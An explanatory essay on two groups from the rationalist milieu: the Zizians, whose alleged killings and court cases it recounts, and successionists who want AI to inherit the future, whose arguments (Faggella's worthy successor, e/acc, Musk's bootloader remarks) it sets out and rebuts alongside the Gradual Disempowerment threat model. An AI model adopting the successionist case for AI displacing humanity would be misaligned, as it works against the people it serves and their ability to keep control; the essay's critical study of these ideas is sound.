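No one knows whether rationalists form such groups more often than other people do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Testing this would require a count of all rationalist houses and projects, including the unremarkable ones, and a similar count for another community of young people in an expensive city. Either way, Brennan advises keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having friends outside the group, and distrusting any long chain of reasoning that ends in hurting someone.

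## The Zizians

The Zizians are a small circle around the blogger Ziz LaSota, and the only high-control group formed among rationalists that has been linked to killings. Six people died in violent incidents connected with them between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders coined the name, and according to Newsday, LaSota's lawyers wrote that she "eschews the term Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. No court has yet convicted anyone of the killings, so much of the prosecutors' account is still allegation.

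### The break with the rationalists

LaSota studied computer engineering in Alaska, interned at NASA and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the effective altruists and rationalists. She avidly read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Rents were high, so in 2017 she began recruiting a "Rationalist Fleet" of people to live on boats. They sailed an old tugboat from Alaska, struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it.

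LaSota had meanwhile fallen out with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs the community's workshops. She and her friends accused CFAR and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donations and ignoring animal suffering. Most of the group were transgender or nonbinary. In November 2019, LaSota, Emma Borhanian and two others protested in robes and masks at a CFAR retreat in Sonoma County. Police responded in force because they wrongly believed the protesters were armed and because children were staying at the site. They arrested all four. Police then mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet, and a SWAT team came to evacuate the retreat. The protesters accused CFAR staff of falsely reporting them as armed and sued the county for wrongful arrest and excessive force, but a court dismissed the case. One of the four,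 who says she left the group in 2022, pleaded no contest to misdemeanor charges in 2026.

Some of the group then moved into converted trucks and trailers on a lot in Vallejo, California. Its owner, Curtis Lind, had kept a boat in the same harbor. Tenants allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and Lind sued them.

### Six deaths

On November 15, 2022, Lind, who was 80, went to fix a water leak. By his account, a group of people stabbed him about 50 times and blinded him in one eye. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian.

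On December 31, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. It was the 30th birthday of their daughter Michelle, who had become friends with LaSota that year. Police searching a Philadelphia hotel for the weapon found LaSota, who had faked her death in a boating accident the previous August. They arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with the investigation. She was released on bail and missed a court date in December 2023.

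Lind was due to testify about the 2022 attack, but on January 17, 2025, someone stabbed him to death outside his property. Prosecutors charged a 22-year-old data scientist with the murder and alleged that he wanted to silence a witness.

Three days later, Border Patrol agents in Vermont stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German mathematician who had been a trader in New York. According to *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (Ramer, 2026), officers had been watching the pair for several days because a hotel employee had reported their guns and black tactical gear. Bauckholt bought aluminum foil that morning and wrapped objects in it, according to an affidavit described by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). Prosecutors say that Youngblut opened fire. Agent David Maland died, and another agent shot back, killing Bauckholt and wounding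 Youngblut. Officers said a database had listed Bauckholt's visa as expired, but it was current.

In February 2025 a landowner in western Maryland recognized LaSota from news coverage and called the police, who arrested her, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank. There have been no deaths since. Two of the six dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the group.

### The court cases

| Case | Defendants | Main charges | Latest stage |
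|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, 2022 | Alexander Leatham, Suri Dao | Murder of Borhanian, because the attack led Lind to shoot | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Killing of Lind, 2025 | The data scientist | Murder | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Killing of the Zajkos, 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Murder, burglary, conspiracy | Charged in June 2026 |
| Killing of Maland, 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Murder, with a possible death sentence | Dispute over evidence, September 2026 |
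| Maryland arrests (state) | LaSota, Zajko, Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offenses | Pretrial hearings in early 2026 |
| Maryland arrests (federal) | LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive | Pretrial, November 2026 |

LaSota, whom prosecutors and newspapers call the group's leader, faces no homicide charge in any of these cases. She has pleaded not guilty to the federal gun charge, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In March 2026 a judge ordered a review of her mental competency. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would act as her own lawyer.

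The murder cases vary in strength. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) quotes the Pennsylvania district attorney, who believes others took part, as saying that if Zajko did not pull the trigger, she was "certainly aligned with those who did." *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the investigation took more than three years and found no "smoking gun". In California, prosecutors lost their main witness against Leatham and Dao when Lind died, and *Courtroom tensions flare as ‘Zizian’ cult murder case nears trial* says they worried that a backup witness was losing his memory.

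Youngblut pleaded not guilty in September 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Woman pleads not guilty to murder in shooting of Border Patrol agent* (2025). She had at first faced lesser charges. VTDigger reported that Pam Bondi, the US attorney general, had already called the shooting a "murder" and named the case in a directive telling prosecutors to seek the death penalty where they could. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyer questioned whether the officers' accounts were accurate and forthright, according to Keays (2026) in *‘Substantial concerns’*. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent* (2026) reports that he had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and feared that officers might delete recordings from their personal phones. The September hearing was the first in more than a year, according to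 Keays (2026) in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.

The group's reputation has become a legal issue. LaSota's lawyers say police searched her trucks illegally. A federal prosecutor replied that media reports about the group gave officers good reason to expect violence, according to Ramer (2026). Those reports may have been accurate, but calling a group a cult can evidently affect how police treat it.

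### Hemispheres and animals

LaSota taught that a person's two brain hemispheres can be separate minds with different values and genders, and that each may be good or evil. The idea is distantly based on experiments with patients whose surgeons had cut the nerve fibers joining the hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. Each half of such a patient's brain could respond to things the other half had not seen. In most people the fibers are intact and the halves constantly exchange information. No research supports the claim that each half has its own gender or moral character.

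The group also tried to free the mind from social conditioning by making one hemisphere of the brain sleep while the other stayed awake, which in practice meant going without sleep. After a member died by suicide in 2018, an anonymous rationalist blamed the technique. LaSota wrote that the person had done it incorrectly, but elsewhere cited the death as proof that the technique worked.

LaSota's circle was strictly vegan. Many effective altruists also think factory farming is a moral disaster, but they usually respond by donating, campaigning and changing their diet. The circle treated eating meat as a grave crime and thought rationalists who tolerated it were unfit to decide what a superintelligence should value. An AI that faithfully adopted human values might also adopt human indifference to animals, which is a serious concern but doesn't justify hurting anybody.

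### Never yielding to a threat

The idea most closely connected to violence is that one must never give in to a threat. It comes from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which also underlies Roko's basilisk.

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrated the point with a blackmailer who can run a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim and the blackmailer $1 million each, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who considers only what happens after the demand arrives will pay. But a person who would refuse never receives the demand, so it is better to be someone who refuses.

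LaSota's circle turned this into a duty to resolutely resist anything they considered wrong, from blackmail to social norms. Their version departs from the original argument in four steps.

1. *From a calculation to a rule.* Suppose the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay but also, by mistake, a fraction *q* of those who would refuse. Someone who pays loses $1,000, and someone who refuses loses *q* × $1 million on average. Refusing is better only if *q* is below one in a thousand. With a less accurate blackmailer, the same reasoning says to pay.
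2. *From blackmail to any pressure.* A blackmailer acts only because she expects to be paid. A landlord sues because tenants owe him rent, and police arrest people who defy them as well as people who comply. Here *q* is close to 1, so refusing prevents nothing and the person bears the full cost.
3. *From refusing to attacking.* The victim in the example simply keeps the $1,000. A policy of violent retaliation is a threat in its own right, and it helps only if opponents foresee it and back down.
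4. *From one stubborn party to two.* If two drivers heading toward each other have both vowed never to swerve, they crash. Governments also make a point of not yielding to threats.

Critics of the decision theory dispute even the original blackmail case, since a victim who has received the demand would be better off paying. But even someone who accepts everything Yudkowsky and Soares argued has no obligation to withhold rent. No trial has established that a defendant reasoned in LaSota's way. The motive alleged in Lind's killing, silencing a witness, is common and can be explained without decision theory.

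### The part played by AI

Fear of AI brought LaSota and some of her friends together and made their quarrels seem very important. She took from Yudkowsky's fiction the idea of "heroic responsibility", which means doing whatever it takes to get the right outcome and never leaving it to the authorities. She also dwelt on Roko's basilisk, and she wrote that transgender women were uniquely suited to AI safety research, which gave many of her readers a special part in saving the world. Someone who believes that the whole future depends on a few people can see a dispute with CFAR over who may attend its events as a fight over the fate of all sentient life.

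The victims outside the group were a landlord, a retirement-age couple and a border agent. None had any known connection with AI, so fear of AI does not explain who was killed. It may have helped make members so committed and hostile to compromise, but the violence seems to have arisen from more immediate disputes.

### Explanations of violence in new religions

Most new religions never kill anyone, so scholars have looked for what set apart the few that did, such as the Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese movement that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

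Isolation is one common explanation, because people who hear only one another's views have no outside friends to object. It fits the Zizians well. They lived on boats and in trucks, and Bauckholt reportedly cut off friends in the fall of 2023, as did Youngblut in May 2024. But a CFAR employee said LaSota sought out people who were already isolated and vulnerable, so isolation may have been a reason for joining as well as a result.

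Apocalyptic belief can also make ordinary morality seem trivial. Catherine Wessinger, who distinguished catastrophic from progressive millennialism, stresses that such belief becomes dangerous mainly in certain circumstances. Outsiders assault some groups, others turn to violence to preserve their ultimate goal when they are failing from within, and a few set out to overthrow the existing order. The Zizians most closely match the second type because they had an ultimate goal and a record of failed projects, but nobody has shown that any of the killings was meant to advance that goal.

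The sociologist John Hall puts more weight on conflict with opponents, including former members, relatives, reporters and the state. In his account, each side's actions confirm the other's fears, as happened before the deadly 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas. The 2019 protest closely fits this pattern: a strange but apparently unarmed demonstration led to arrests and a SWAT deployment, and both sides became more afraid. Hall's account also fits the rent dispute and perhaps the Vermont traffic stop. It explains the Zajko case less well, unless a trial reveals a conflict between the Zajkos and their daughter's friends.

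Newspapers prefer to explain the Zizians by a leader's hold over her followers. Lorne Dawson has argued that charismatic leaders are in an unstable position because they hold no office and must keep proving themselves, so they may respond to a challenge by demanding more from followers or provoking a crisis. The group's vocabulary came from LaSota's blog, and the group is named after her. But members deny having a leader, and no public evidence shows that she ordered a killing.

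On the evidence so far, isolation and escalating conflict explain the violence better than prophecy or a leader's orders do. But many peaceful communes and monasteries are also isolated, expect the end of the world, distrust the state or revere a leader, which weakens all four explanations.

### Warnings and responsibility

Rationalists point out that they noticed the danger early. Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and behavior at earlier events, but a committee overruled her. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. After the 2019 protest, an anonymous community member published a warning that called the group a cult and named it the "Zizians". The man accused of killing Lind later dictated a letter from jail, addressed to Yudkowsky, saying that he had once been Yudkowsky's follower. Yudkowsky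 refused to read it, saying that an audience should not be a reward for crime.

The community had broken with LaSota three years before the first killing, which is good evidence that it did not support the group. But an anonymous post is a weak safeguard, and exclusion cuts members off from the people most able to argue with them in the group's own terms.

Critics reply that the Zizians took most of their ideas from the community that expelled them, including the decision theory, heroic responsibility and the belief that a few clever people must save the world. Brennan, writing from inside that community, likewise blames its habit of acting on whatever a convincing argument implies. The critics are right about where the ideas came from, but that does not make Yudkowsky or CFAR culpable for killings that they neither encouraged nor could have foreseen in any detail, and thousands of people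 read the same essays without hurting anyone. The community can still have good reason to change a habit that contributed to the killings.

### What one group can show about a movement

Seven alleged Zizians were in jail in January 2026, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. They knew one another and their cases are connected, so statistically they are closer to one event than to seven. This makes it misleading to express them as a percentage of the rationalist community, which would be 0.14 percent if the community had 5,000 committed members, an invented but plausible figure.

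One violent group is weak evidence of how often the rationalist community produces them. If such groups arise independently and at random, the standard 95 percent interval around one observed case runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 expected cases. The community might produce a violent group once in forty repetitions of its history, or it might typically produce five and have been lucky to produce only one. Even this range is biased in critics' favor, since people began asking about rationalist violence only because the Zizians had made the news.

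Some rationalists had hoped that training in clear thinking would protect people from groups of this kind. This one case is enough to show that it does not always do so, because LaSota and several of her friends were highly educated, had read the essays on bias and had attended the workshops.

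## Successionists, who want AI to inherit the world

Successionists want AI to inherit the future even if humans die out. LaSota's circle quarreled with other rationalists over whose values a superintelligence should adopt, but successionists doubt that it needs human values at all. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the view. It has no church or membership list, and it spreads mostly through talks, blog posts, podcasts and a few private meetings.

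### Four views under one name

People whom critics call successionists hold at least four different views, and often more than one at a time.

Some people think machines should simply replace humans, and the roboticist Hans Moravec came close to this view. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "this is the end" because human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing AI. He thought people should welcome the "post-biological life" that would follow, in which "the children of our minds" would flourish. Children don't usually cause their parents' deaths, so calling AIs children makes extinction sound too much like an ordinary change of generations.

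Others would accept replacement only by something that deserved to take over. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly leave the future to it. A machine that killed everyone to make paperclips would fail his test. The economist Robin Hanson has a less demanding standard. He uses Moravec's phrase "mind children" for AIs and argues that distant human descendants will probably have strange values too. He therefore sees much of the fear of AI as fear of the future in general.

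A third group hopes that humans will become machines or merge with them. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, reports that Sam Altman thinks people can survive superintelligence only if they "merge" with it. Altman has also signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hopes to preserve brains so that someone can digitize them later. In this version of successionism, people alive today expect to be among the successors, so they would not be giving up the world to others.

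Finally, some say AI will take over no matter what anyone does. Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls the "succession to AI" inevitable. He grants that the machines may "displace us from existence" but concludes that "we should not resist". An employee of a large AI company expected AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule people permanently, but told the writer Ruxandra Teslo, "It's not my preferred outcome" (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). The employee feared extinction more than AI rule.

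Resistance could be worthwhile even if succession is inevitable. Everyone dies eventually, but doctors still treat patients because it matters when and how people die. Predicting succession can also help bring it about, if the prediction persuades people who could have prevented it to stop trying.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best case for inevitability in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how humans could lose control without any AI plotting against them. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI becomes the cheaper or better option in each role, that need disappears. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its voters. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace still more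 people. Anyone who holds back loses out to competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe and look for ways to prevent it. Sutton advises acceptance because of the same forecast, so he and they disagree mostly about values.

### Torres's objection to the label

Émile Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL argument, objects that the word "successionism" understates the problem by suggesting that only people who favor newly built, independent AIs want humanity replaced. Many others in Silicon Valley oppose being replaced by such AIs but hope that "posthumans", radically transformed versions of themselves, will take over. Torres sees the two camps as arguing over which kind of extinction is best.

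Torres distinguishes between creating or becoming a posthuman species and having that species replace ordinary humans. Someone who wants only the first holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this view implausible because posthumans who ran the world would have no use for ordinary humans and could put the resources humans consume to other uses.

The complaint has some force. Moravec's scheme left in doubt whether an uploaded mind is the same person as the original. If it is not, then if everyone uploaded, everyone would die, even though each person chose it and expected to survive. Whether merging counts as succession therefore depends on an unsolved problem about personal identity.

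But Torres moves too quickly from what people hope for to what Torres expects to happen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital minds carry risks but might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out, but still gives him as an example of a "pro-extinctionist". Torres also includes Yudkowsky, partly because he wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways". That remark is weak evidence that he favors extinction, since he campaigns to stop the machines he thinks would kill everyone. Someone who wants humans and posthumans to coexist may be naive about how posthumans would behave, but that does not mean they want humans to die out.

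### Larry Page's remark and Elon Musk's post

The most famous successionist remark comes secondhand from the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled in his book *Life 3.0* an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page at Musk's birthday party. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, which dates the party to 2015, Tegmark remembered Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. When Musk worried about what would happen to humans, Page reportedly called him a "speciesist", someone who treats other beings as inferior merely because of their species.

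Tegmark was there, and Musk has told much the same story, so the argument very probably took place, though the exact words are less certain. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places the quarrel in 2013, and Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, has an interest in the story. Page does not seem to have given his own version. A remark made late at a party is also poor evidence of a settled philosophy, let alone of Google's plans.

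Musk's own position has since become harder to distinguish from the one he attributed to Page. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this possibility was unfortunately more and more probable. He repeated the idea in April 2025 without saying that he hoped it was wrong or calling it unfortunate. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, explains the metaphor. A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when someone turns a computer on and then stops running, although it usually stays on the machine.

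On October 5, 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, which competes with Musk's AI company, also read it as a statement about a successor species.

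That reading is reasonable, but the post describes what would count as success for a bootloader and leaves open whether humans would still exist afterward. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) describes the post as a new version of Musk's earlier warning and notes that he was still raising concerns about AI safety.

Two weeks later, Musk explained his views at more length in an interview with Isaacson. According to the Chinese excerpts in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he still considers AI a threat to human survival, but says no individual can stop the race to build it, so he would rather take part and try to steer. He does not think people can stay in control of something vastly smarter than they are. He expects it to treat them roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without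 governing them. To get this result, he wants developers to make AI curious and committed to truth, so that it finds human civilization too interesting to destroy.

On this evidence, Musk thinks the loss of human control is inevitable, hopes that humans survive it, and has come to see something grand in it. He has not said that humans should die out. Even so, his safety plan is weak, because a curious being may want to experiment. Scientists have been curious about chimpanzees, and for decades some of them infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis in experiments.

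### The Worthy Successor meetings

Faggella has tried to take his idea beyond his blog. In June 2025 he held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a $30 million San Francisco mansion. About 100 people came, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), which summarizes a *Wired* report. Faggella wrote on LinkedIn that they included most of the important philosophers of AGI and the founders of companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. According to Tangermann's *Perchance to Dream*, he said he held the event because people at the big AI companies know AGI "is likely to end humanity" but their incentives keep them from discussing it.

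The talks were less uniform than the event's title suggests. *Wired* reported that Davis, who later wrote the essay on bootloaders, doubted that anyone could translate human values into code and proposed building AI that would look for more universal ones. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that building AI without understanding consciousness risked enslaving something that can suffer or trusting something that can't. Faggella said a worthy successor must be conscious and able to keep developing and creating new kinds of experience.

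In September 2025 Faggella held another symposium, by invitation only, at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel was allowed to attend on the condition that she name nobody except the keynote speakers she quoted, according to her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

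Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He asked whether people wanted to tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs) or to ask "the cosmic questions". The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave for coming.

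These meetings let readers and podcast listeners meet each other. Organized groups in a cultic milieu often start to form this way, but nothing so far suggests that one has formed here. Guests made no commitment and had no obligation to Faggella, and many probably came to make contacts or out of curiosity. The rule against naming guests may have encouraged frank conversation, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing which of the company employees agreed with the speakers.

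### Faggella's argument from moral value

Faggella writes that creating a worthy successor is "the great (and ultimately, only) moral aim" of AGI. He calls what matters "potentia", a term from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza for a being's power to persist and act. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, by a writer who used to share the view, glosses it as "the spark of life" and compares Faggella's duty to a divine mandate. The argument goes roughly as follows:

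1. The universe has moral value because of the conscious experience and creative power in it.
2. The species that carries these things has no special importance of its own.
3. AI could carry far more of them than humans can, including kinds of value that no human can imagine.
4. People ought to do whatever will produce the most moral value.
5. So people ought to build such an AI and let it take over, even if humans die out.

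Much of this is plausible. Most people would think it wrong to torture a friendly alien, which suggests that a being's suffering can matter whether or not it is human. Shapiro now rejects the conclusion but still finds no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines.

But if species doesn't matter, it follows at most that a conscious AI would count as much as a human does. The AI would then have a claim to decent treatment, but no one would have a reason to get rid of humans, just as discovering a new population on a remote island would give no one a reason to get rid of everyone else.

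Faggella gets from equality to replacement by assuming that people must produce as much total value as they can. On that assumption, individuals matter only as containers for value, and destroying one is acceptable if a larger one is available. The same principle would support killing a mildly happy person to make room for a happier one. Most people find this monstrous, though a few utilitarian philosophers have accepted it. Because the theory is controversial, Faggella's conclusion is at least as uncertain.

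Even if the theory is right, the argument still requires that AI be unable to flourish unless humans disappear, and Faggella offers no premise about that. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so successors that left one to humans would give up at most one part in 100 billion of the galaxy's stars. Almost any value in human life would outweigh that loss. Someone who cares only about total value should therefore still want AI to spread through space and leave the Earth alone.

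Potentia also has no exact definition, which makes it hard to refute Faggella and hard for engineers to know whether they have built what he wants. The vagueness does let him avoid a common problem. People who try to name the one thing that makes life valuable usually pick something that would be worthless in its purest form. Random noise, for example, is more complex than a symphony by a standard mathematical measure, the length of the shortest program that could reproduce a thing.

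### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, reaches a similar place by way of physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts under the name Based Beff Jezos, began the movement with others in 2022. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" that is about "having faith" in the universe's tendency to produce ever more intelligent systems, and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Its founding texts draw on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about the origin of life. Their argument has four steps:

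1. When an outside source such as the sun drives energy through matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy.
2. Life, intelligence and market economies are increasingly powerful arrangements of this kind, so the universe favors them.
3. Advanced AI would capture and use energy on a much greater scale, and it could spread beyond Earth.
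4. So people should build it as fast as possible, whether or not humans remain in charge.

The argument starts from real physics. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature *T*, the probability of any particular microscopic process, compared with the probability of the same process running backwards, is

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *Q* is the heat that the process releases and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If a process releases heat equal to ten times *kT*, it is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. England's proposal was that matter may drift into organized forms because changes that release a lot of heat are so hard to undo.

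The formula compares the likelihood of a process only with that of its own reverse. It doesn't show that processes that release more heat are more likely than different ones that release less, or that physics favors intelligence. Burning down a library dissipates energy much faster than reading the books. Accelerationists can answer that a civilization will dissipate more in the long run, but that prediction comes from their views about civilization and technology, and the thermodynamics adds little.

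A bigger problem is the step from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about how things are can't by themselves establish how they should be. Physics also leads corpses to decay and the sun to cool, but nobody has a duty to speed these up, and medicine consists largely of resisting such tendencies. If the universe were certain to produce superintelligence, nobody would need to help. If it isn't certain, accelerationists need an ethical argument for helping this tendency in particular.

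Successionists can argue that societies that seek growth tend to outcompete those that don't, so people who want their way of life to survive should accelerate growth. This practical advice is sometimes good, but it appeals to people's interest in their own survival, so it can't support building something that replaces them.

Someone who accepts that intelligence should fill the universe still needs a reason to hurry. If intelligence could flourish for 10 billion years, a ten-year delay would lose about one-billionth of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a permanent disaster, such as an unconscious AI wiping out all conscious life, by more than one in a billion. Nick Bostrom made this point in 2003, long before e/acc existed. By this reasoning, people who take the cosmic view seriously should be extremely cautious.

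Verdon's word "meta-religion" is partly a joke, like much of what e/acc posts, but it fits the doctrine fairly well. E/acc holds that the universe has a direction, that this direction is good, and that people find their purpose by serving it. Under a functional definition of religion, the doctrine serves some of the functions of one. But e/acc lacks a moral community in Durkheim's sense, because its followers share memes, social media labels and a dislike of regulation, and have few lasting duties to one another.

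Many of e/acc's famous supporters also seem not to believe the doctrine. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he has also described AI as a tool that people will own and control, which is close to what Carson told the successionists in New York. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up program Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer hardware company. An investor can like fast growth and light regulation without wanting humanity to give way to AI. The accelerationists have mostly lobbied for ordinary business aims like these.

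### Partiality, consciousness and consent

The oldest reply to Page's charge of speciesism is that partiality isn't always prejudice. Most people think a mother's relationship to her child gives her a special reason to save that child from a fire before a stranger's. She can do so without claiming that her child has more value. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity on similar grounds. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans, and thought that a person who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for.

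*why i am not a successionist* applies this to AI. The essay prefers a future where people's actual descendants spread slowly to one where AIs spread faster and produce more total welfare. It accepts that trying to build a worthy successor would make sense if human extinction were nearly certain anyway, and objects only to choosing AI over humanity because it would be "better".

Successionists answer that racists also appeal to loyalty. The comparison is unfair because partiality to humans doesn't permit cruelty to conscious AIs, just as a mother's love for her child doesn't permit her to push another child into a fire. Nobody wrongs the successor by not building it, since it doesn't exist yet.

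Hanson's point about descendants is harder to answer, because people living 10,000 years from now may share so little with people today that favoring them over machines that learned from human culture seems arbitrary. *why i am not a successionist* considers the related argument that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should also be glad of a faster simulation of the same process. Perhaps loyalty to remote descendants is weak, but this helps successionists less than it seems to, because AI might displace people within decades, including the children and grandchildren of those alive today.

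Even people who are open to AI replacing humans worry that it might not be conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and had art, philosophy and curiosity beyond what their goals required. He suggests that a million copies of one model working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He also notes that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, and that current AI has nothing like them. This is only weak evidence that AI isn't conscious, because a computer might produce consciousness in some other way, but there is not much better evidence on either side.

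If AIs aren't conscious, replacing humans with them would leave a universe full of activity with nobody there to experience it. Faggella agrees that this would be a disaster, so he requires that any AI successor be conscious. But no one has a reliable test for consciousness. A language model learns from text by people who describe their feelings, so it can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. If humans died out and their AI successors weren't conscious, nobody could correct the mistake.

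The simplest objection is that nobody has asked the people who would be replaced. Torres asserts, without citing a survey, that almost none of the 8.3 billion people alive want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over. The true share is surely a bit higher, but it would be very surprising if most people wanted this. Altman once imagined being an outsider to OpenAI, and wondered why its staff should "get to decide what happens to me".

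Successionists can reply that people never consent to the future. Nobody voted on the industrial revolution, and parents have children without asking the neighbors. But having a child doesn't threaten the neighbors' lives, and the people who developed steam engines weren't aiming for a world without people. Some enthusiasts also expect the public to agree once it understands how good the future could be. If so, they can make their argument and wait for the public's answer. They should probably do this before superintelligence arrives, since agreement means little from people influenced by something far more persuasive than they are.

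### Kulveit's explanation of why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers successionism false and dangerous. He has also tried to explain its appeal without relying on that judgment. In his explanation, ideas compete for people's attention, and one can spread because it makes its holders feel better, even if it is wrong.

Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. This produces cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Kulveit finds other sources of discomfort too. The thought of becoming obsolete is sad, and the thought of extinction is dreadful. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

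A story that removed all this discomfort at once would have an advantage over its rivals. In it, AI developers would be heroes, history would be on their side and the future would be good. Successionism offers such a story by making the feared outcome the goal. People can assemble it from familiar parts: contempt for human failings, concern for the rights of AIs, and the belief that history moves in one direction. Kulveit adds that chatbots may help spread milder versions, since some talk readily about cosmic evolution and a partnership between humans and machines.

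Readers of Kulveit's essay on LessWrong objected that this kind of explanation could discredit any belief, including his own. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has suggested that people like to believe in AI catastrophe because it lets them feel they know a momentous secret. One reader wondered whether being nearly certain of doom might itself be comfortable, since someone who expects to fail can't be blamed much for failing.

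Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful or make accurate predictions, such as the rule that drivers stop at red lights. He argued that successionism has neither advantage and that almost no philosophers defend the versions he had in mind, so its spread needs another explanation. This is a fair answer, but it makes his original argument less ambitious. Readers can know that successionism needs a psychological explanation only after they conclude that the arguments for it are bad, so the psychology can't replace answering Faggella and Verdon.

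The explanation also fits some successionists better than others. Moravec was writing about machines inheriting human culture in 1978, when hardly anyone in AI felt guilty that their work might cause extinction. Another reader suggested that many successionists never felt fear or sadness, because they assumed progress is good. Kulveit can accept both points, since he is explaining why an old idea has become more popular. But they limit how much the discomfort explains.

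He expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to AGI development. If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among similar engineers who build something else. A survey could test this, but no one seems to have done one.

### How many people hold these views

The most commonly repeated estimate is that 5 to 10 percent of people in AI would accept human extinction. It appears to come from Critch, who wrote from memory in 2023 that more than 5 percent of the AI professionals he had discussed extinction risk with had argued that extinction by AI would be morally okay, and about another 5 percent that it would be good.

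Critch knows the field well, and there is no reason to doubt his honesty. But his estimate rests on his memory of private conversations, and he didn't report how many there were. If there were 40, 5 percent would be two people. People who choose to discuss extinction with a safety researcher are also unlikely to be typical. And some people argue for shocking positions to see whether anyone can refute them, particularly in a community that enjoys this. His estimate is good evidence that such people exist in AI and aren't extremely rare in his circles, but it can't support a percentage for the whole profession.

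Other estimates are vaguer. *why i am not a successionist* claims that a "large fraction" of the AI safety community would prefer a sufficiently good AI successor to humanity's own descendants, but gives no data. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and longtime critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about AI, told the *Wall Street Journal* that only a small number of people hold the belief but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence." Futurism repeats the remark. Page, given his former position at Google, would be an example if Tegmark remembered correctly.

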